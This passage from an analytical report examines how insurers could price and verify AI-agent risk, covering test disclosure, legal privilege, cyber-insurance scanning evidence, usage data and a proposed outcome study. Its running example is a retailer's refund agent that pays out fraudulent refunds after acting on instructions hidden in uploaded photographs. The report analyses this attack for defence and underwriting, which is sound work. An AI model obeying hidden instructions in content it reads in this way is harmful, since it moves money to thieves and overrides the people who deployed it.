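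If customers sue over leaked addresses, monthly tests and prompt repairs can help the retailer argue that it took reasonable care. A record of 11 severe weaknesses repaired on time would make a twelfth look less like neglect, though it would not excuse a missed deadline. The retailer should send a hash of each report to its broker or another outsider on the day the report is finished, so it can later show that nobody rewrote the report after a theft.

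Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. A company with good records could produce such a report much faster, but a strict requirement might delay payment to a small company that needs the money to recover. The same records should be enough to support a modest claim without a long investigation.

### Does testing reward ignorance?

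Some companies may conclude that they are safer without a test record. If the retailer had never tried hidden text in photographs, its finance director would have had nothing to disclose in March, and the 45-day repair deadline would never have started. The insurer might then have paid for the May thefts in full.

This objection is partly right, because the UK's duty of reasonable search covers information already available and does not clearly require a company to create new information by attacking its own systems. An insurer that asks only about known weaknesses therefore gives careless applicants an advantage.

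Not knowing about their security weaknesses would probably not have helped Hamilton or ICS. A 2021 audit found critical weaknesses in Hamilton's security, and the city's auditor general later reported that staff had largely not implemented the recommendations, according to the Hamilton Independent. But the insurer refused the claim because of the missing safeguard, which investigators could have discovered without the audit. Travelers likewise learned about ICS's authentication by investigating the attack.

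The objection is stronger for AI agents, because weaknesses like the one in the kettle photograph may not be visible until somebody tries to exploit them. But an insurer can ask whether an applicant tests its agent, and refuse cover or charge more if it does not. An untested agent also remains easier to steal from. In the example, the retailer got into trouble because it took 71 days to repair a weakness that its testers had rated severe. If it had finished the repair by 24 April, the March report would have been evidence in its favour.

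### Legal privilege and its limits

A company might ask its lawyers to commission the tests, hoping to keep the results confidential. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. US courts also protect material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret. The retailer might be able to withhold a lawyer's memo about the kettle, but it could not deny that the agent had paid the refund.

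This protection can be narrow. After a hacker stole data about roughly 100 million Americans from Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020).

Capital One had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work before the breach. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The retailer's monthly rounds would be even harder to protect, because it runs them as part of its ordinary business and has no particular lawsuit in mind.

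After a serious loss, the retailer could run two investigations. In one, engineers would find and repair the fault and write a factual report that the insurer could read. Lawyers would direct the other and use it to assess possible lawsuits. The retail chain Target used a similar arrangement, and in 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the lawyer-led investigation's documents. But running two investigations costs more, and sharing a privileged report with an insurer may end its protection. A company also generally cannot use a report to prove that it took care while withholding that report from the other side.

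### Making openness less costly

Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to that system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. They also propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and less friction for companies that report voluntarily.

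Other retailers could learn about hidden text in photographs from such a database without being told which company found it. But the retailer's own reports could still be used in court unless lawmakers legally protected them. Broad protection might deprive customers whose addresses leaked of their best evidence that the retailer had ignored a warning. Lawmakers could limit the protection to the copy sent to the database and leave the original test report available in a lawsuit.

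Insurers could also offer the retailer a discount for sharing every test result, which would give it less reason to hide bad results than a discount for good ones would. The insurer would have to avoid raising the price too sharply after the first bad report, or the retailer might give up the discount and stop sharing.

More directly, the retailer could ask the insurer to agree in the policy not to treat a disclosed weakness as a known circumstance, as long as the retailer keeps an agreed temporary safeguard in place and finishes the repair on time. This would protect companies that test and repair, but it would not have helped the retailer in May, because its repair deadline had passed 18 days before the first theft.

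## Whether testing during the policy reduces losses

Some insurers believe that customers have fewer or smaller claims if someone keeps checking their systems after the policy begins. Trout and colleagues want to apply this idea to AI agents. If they are right, the refund agent's monthly rounds of testing could save both the retailer and the insurer money, and the insurer might reasonably help pay for them. Most of the evidence comes from cyber insurance, where the checks are rather different.

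### How cyber insurers check their customers

Early cyber insurers relied on a questionnaire or a single audit before the policy began. Some now sell "active insurance", which means scanning customers' systems throughout the policy. A scan works roughly like this:

1. The insurer lists the internet addresses that seem to belong to the customer.
2. Its software connects to each address. The program at the other end often replies with its name and version.
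3. The insurer compares the replies with lists of known flaws.
4. If it finds a match, it alerts the customer and may help with the repair.
5. It scans again later, and can take an unrepaired flaw into account at renewal.

The insurer can use the same software to scan thousands of customers and needs no password, but it can make mistakes. The Shostack + Friends Blog describes an email from the cyber insurer Coalition warning a small consultancy that it was exposed to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The consultancy disagreed, and a week later Coalition accepted that the alert was wrong. The blogger suspects that Coalition had found a real flaw at a cloud provider and attributed it to the customer.

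Even if scans like this clearly reduced cyber losses, adversarial testing would still need its own evidence, because it finds different problems and works differently. A scan could find an outdated program on the retailer's web server, but it could not show that the refund agent acts on text hidden in a photograph. Finding that out requires uploading photographs and watching what the payment tool does, and an insurer that tried this on the live agent without permission could trigger real refunds. The result is also less clear-cut than a scan's. An outdated program is either there or not, while the photograph attack worked in 8 of 20 repeats.

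### Loss ratios of US cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues base their case mainly on loss ratios that the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups reported to state regulators from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios averaged 29%, and consistently did more than 20% better than the market. When ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues think this suggests that careful underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims. They also point to low loss ratios at Beazley and Corvus, two insurers that offer such help.

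The comparison ranks insurers by the loss ratio itself, so the best quarter would beat the market even if all 20 insurers were equally good. If they were, and luck made their loss ratios vary around the same average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points, the average gap between the best five and the worst five would be about 53 points. With a standard deviation of 30, it would be about 73. Luck alone could therefore produce gaps like those in 2019 and 2020 if a year of heavy ransomware losses also made results more erratic.

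Luck probably doesn't explain everything, since insurers of this size spread their risk over many customers. But the comparison does not separate insurers that scan from those that don't, and even a real difference between the two groups could have several causes. In this hypothetical example, an insurer starts with $10 million in premiums and $6 million in claims, a loss ratio of 60%.

| What changes | Premiums | Claims | New loss ratio | Did the insurer prevent any losses? |
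|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning prevents a quarter of claims | $10 million | $4.5 million | 45% | Yes |
| The insurer raises its prices by a third | $13.3 million | $6 million | 45% | No |
| It drops a few risky customers | $9 million | $4.05 million | 45% | No, because those customers still suffer losses |
| Criminals attack less often | $10 million | $4.5 million | 45% | No |

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that pricing affects the gap between insurers, which they say narrowed after 2020 as higher premiums made up for higher losses. They argue, plausibly, that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, but their alternative explanation combines choosing customers carefully with making customers safer. They also cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. An insurer could achieve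 that by using scans to turn people away, without helping anyone fix a flaw.

A loss ratio also leaves out losses the policy doesn't pay for. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. An insurer could improve its loss ratio by paying a smaller share of the same losses.

### Insured companies, scans and security measures

Comparing insured companies with the economy as a whole avoids some of these problems. Trout and colleagues cite what they call a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy.

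The figures come from Allianz, which sells cyber insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Claims Severity Drops 50% as Threats Shifting to Smaller Targets* describes them differently, as a comparison of insurance industry data with the economic impact of cybercrime. If that is right, the comparison uses two different measures. Policy limits may lower the insured figure, while an estimate of economic impact may include costs that no policy covers. Companies that buy cyber insurance may also have had better security to begin with.

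Allianz attributes the gap to policyholders' awareness of the risk and to precautions they took, many of which were conditions of cover. It also found that customers' own decisions influenced the size of the loss in more than 80% of large claims. Its analysts presumably judged this after each loss, when it is easy to see what would have helped. To measure how much a precaution reduces claims, they would also need to know how many companies did not take it and still had no claim.

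Average claims may also be shrinking partly because attackers have moved to smaller companies, as the headline in Risk & Insurance suggests. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) credits large insured companies with stronger security and better preparation, and says the gap between insured and uninsured is widening. Both explanations could be true, since criminals may look for easier victims when big companies improve their security. In that case, the insurer's customers would be safer, but some of their losses would have moved to other people.

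The Geneva Association (2026) reports that the median annual loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. This does not prove that insurers' checks failed, because losses might have risen even faster without them.

Internet scans do seem able to identify companies at risk. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) cites earlier work that used them to predict data breaches with high accuracy. But it explains why the method works poorly for many small businesses. The US has more than 30 million small and medium-sized businesses, and many have no internet equipment of their own to scan. Researchers also have to work out which internet addresses belong to which company before they can compare scans with breaches.

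A breach may not lead to an insurance claim, because the loss may fall below the deductible or outside the policy. A scan can also predict breaches without preventing any. For example, an old program on a web server may be a sign that the company is careless, and replacing it would then do little about the company's other weaknesses.

### The sceptics and their critics

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance grew without doing much for security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. People hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and then reward customers for taking them. Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons why this mostly did not happen:

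- Companies kept many incidents quiet, and insurers had a reason not to record details that somebody suing their customers might obtain.
- Attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. The rise in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- Questionnaires could not show whether a customer had set up its safeguards properly.

As a result, they say, most insurers base the price on a company's revenue and industry, so improving security does not lower the premium. This seems to conflict with the discounts for good security that Trout and colleagues describe, unless those discounts are rare or usually small. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess, because the technology changes quickly and few insurers have the expertise. They make an exception for narrow performance guarantees, but otherwise want governments to require tests and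 incident reports instead of waiting for insurers.

Trout (2026), who also led the writing of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, replied to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He says that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome their lack of information by scanning continuously, getting data from cloud companies and agreeing that customers need certain safeguards. He adds that it is fairly cheap to test a working AI system by attacking it, which nobody could do with early nuclear power plants. Trout did the underlying research before joining AIUC, which sells such tests.

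Trout also argues that crude pricing can reduce harm, because a premium that rises with a company's size or use of AI discourages excessive risk. At the retailer, such a premium might discourage the managers from giving the agent more work, but it would give them no reason to fix the photograph weakness.

The two sides partly agree. Trout accepts that insurers need better incident data and help from lawmakers. CSIS accepts much of the sceptics' criticism, saying that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' safeguards. It wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI safeguards. An outside verifier could spread the cost of expertise over many insurers, but someone would still have to check that its tests were demanding.

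The best precedent for sharing data comes from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began a project to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. They published safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also spread during those years, so the project cannot explain the whole decline.

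Pooled claims could help in the same way with an AI agent's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a returns policy. Theft is harder to reduce this way because fraudsters respond to each new safeguard. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurance can encourage crime, for example if ransomware gangs expect an insurer to pay.

### Whether insurers enforce their requirements

Competition makes it harder for an insurer to impose inconvenient requirements. Suppose one insurer offers the retailer a policy for $41,750 and requires monthly adversarial tests, which cost $60,000 a year. Another charges $45,000 and requires only a questionnaire. The second option costs the retailer $56,750 less a year, so it is the better deal unless the tests prevent enough theft to make up the difference or the first policy offers much better cover.

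Trout and colleagues believe this happened in cyber insurance. When insurers were competing hard for customers, underwriters had little power to demand better security. If reinsurers and regulators had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, they argue, multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner and the ransomware surge would have done less damage. Nobody can test that directly, but it fits the sceptics' account of the same years. One insurance customer, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, offers the opinion, which the blog itself calls cynical, that insurers win customers by asking vague questions and don't check the answers because checking is expensive.

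Insurers enforce some requirements after a loss, as they did over multi-factor authentication in the Hamilton and International Control Services cases. Refusing a claim may frighten other customers into complying, but it comes too late to prevent that loss. If an insurer wants the refund agent's tests to reduce losses, it has to read the results during the policy and follow up on late repairs.

### AI losses recorded by late 2026

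Insurers have started to see AI claims, but the records contain little information about companies like the retailer. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), Allianz Commercial said in a November report that it is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. These include accidents involving allegedly defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of commercial insurance losses. Allianz thinks the true total is higher, because insurers may record an AI loss as a cyber, crime or product liability claim.

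Other sources cover different parts of the picture:

| Source | What it counts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, quoted by Allianz | 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025 | An incident need not lead to a claim |
| Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* | A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits | Companies that only use AI barely appear |
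| J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) | 426 lawsuits by the end of June 2026 | Most concern copyright and other creators' claims |
| Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* | Underwriters' reports of rising losses in lawyers' professional insurance | It covers one profession |
| Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) | Claims data from more than 110,000 cyber policyholders | It looks at how AI changes cyber risk, not at how insured agents fail |

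The study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits is probably *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US research organisation RAND in 2026, two weeks before Sellers's article. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. Neither is the retailer's main worry. The 41 refund thefts in July and August would probably appear in none of these sources, because a $7,380 loss is too small to sue over and the retailer had no reason to publicise the thefts.

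The rise in incidents is also weak evidence of whether AI systems are becoming safer. MIT's count grew by 48% in 2025, while Trout and colleagues say that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled. Failures per dollar spent may have fallen, or people may have reported a smaller share of failures. Public databases rarely record what an incident cost.

To find out whether testing predicts losses, researchers would need test results from before each failure, and results for similar systems that did not fail. The incident and lawsuit counts don't include these results. Trout and colleagues treat the question as open and expect insurers to learn which tests best predict losses, and which safeguards reduce them, only after auditing many customers and following their claims.

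### From frequent audits to usage data

Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors examine each customer in depth every year, and testers repeat their attacks every few months with the latest methods. This is expensive, but insurers should learn what matters from it. In the second, model and cloud computing providers would send insurers data about how customers use AI.

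| Data from the provider | What it could reveal at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The model version in use | The retailer has switched models since its last test |
| Whether the provider's content filter is on | An engineer has turned it off |
| How often the provider blocks requests | Somebody may be trying out attacks |
| Which tools the agent uses, and how often | Refunds have suddenly increased |
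| How often the agent asks for human approval | Staff no longer review suspicious refunds |
| The general subjects of conversations | Customers have started asking for financial advice |

Such data would arrive throughout the policy at little cost to the retailer, which could make cover affordable for small companies. Large thefts would be easier to spot in it than small ones. At 20,000 refunds a month, the 41 thefts over 23 days added only about 0.3% to the number of refunds, so nobody would have noticed them in the totals. But the fraudsters needed at least 450 refunds of up to $200 each to steal $90,000 in three days in May, which added about 22% to the usual number for those days.

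Usage data cannot reveal a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, so it can replace some audits but not adversarial tests. Trout and colleagues expect audits to continue for risky or unusual systems. They also expect automated attacks to make regular testing cheaper.

Sharing the data can also expose private information. Conversations with the refund agent contain names, addresses and complaints, and the agent's instructions may reveal how the retailer detects fraud. Trout and colleagues suggest sharing only anonymous totals about what the model writes, which would protect customers much better than sharing conversations. But the data they propose sharing also includes records of individual actions and the structure of the agent's instructions. The retailer should know what the insurer receives, how long it keeps the data and whether it can use it to dispute a claim.

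The insurer would depend heavily on the providers. A provider could raise its price for the data, stop supplying it or give one insurer better access than another. The provider would also have a conflict of interest if a policy excluded losses caused by the underlying model, because the insurer might use the provider's own records to decide whether the model was to blame. A retailer that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would have no model provider to send the data.

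### A study that could settle the question

Insurers could find out whether test scores predict losses by following a group of insured agents from the start:

1. **Choose comparable systems.** They might recruit several hundred customer service agents that can issue refunds, and record each one's payment limit, number of conversations and underlying model.
2. **Test them before cover begins.** Independent testers would attack every agent with the same methods and number of attempts, then test again after any repairs.
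3. **Lock the results.** The researchers would store the scores and their planned analysis where nobody could change them later.
4. **Record every loss for at least a year.** This includes losses below the deductible. Otherwise an agent with a $25,000 deductible would seem safer than an identical one with a $1,000 deductible.
5. **Hide the scores from the people who classify the losses.** They might otherwise look harder for failures in agents that did badly.
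6. **Compare similar agents.** If agents with low attack success rates lose less than others with the same payment limit and amount of use, the test has some predictive value.

The researchers should include agents whose owners could not get insurance. If insurers rejected all the worst performers, the remaining agents might be too alike for the scores to predict anything.

A good result would justify using scores to set prices, but it would not prove that testing reduces losses. Companies with low attack success rates may also have better fraud teams, and those teams may be preventing the losses. To separate the effect of testing from that of the fraud teams, the researchers could randomly assign half the companies to start monthly tests immediately and the other half a year later. Both groups would keep their usual safeguards, and the researchers would immediately tell every company about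 any severe weakness found in the first test. Telling them would be fairer to the companies but might reduce the difference between the groups.

The study needs more companies when losses are rarer. If 10% of agents normally suffer a substantial theft each year and monthly testing halves that, the researchers would need about 870 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a halving of data leaks that affect 1% of companies a year, they would need more than 9,000. Several insurers might be able to study theft by pooling their customers, but even a large group would struggle to measure the effect on leaks within a year.
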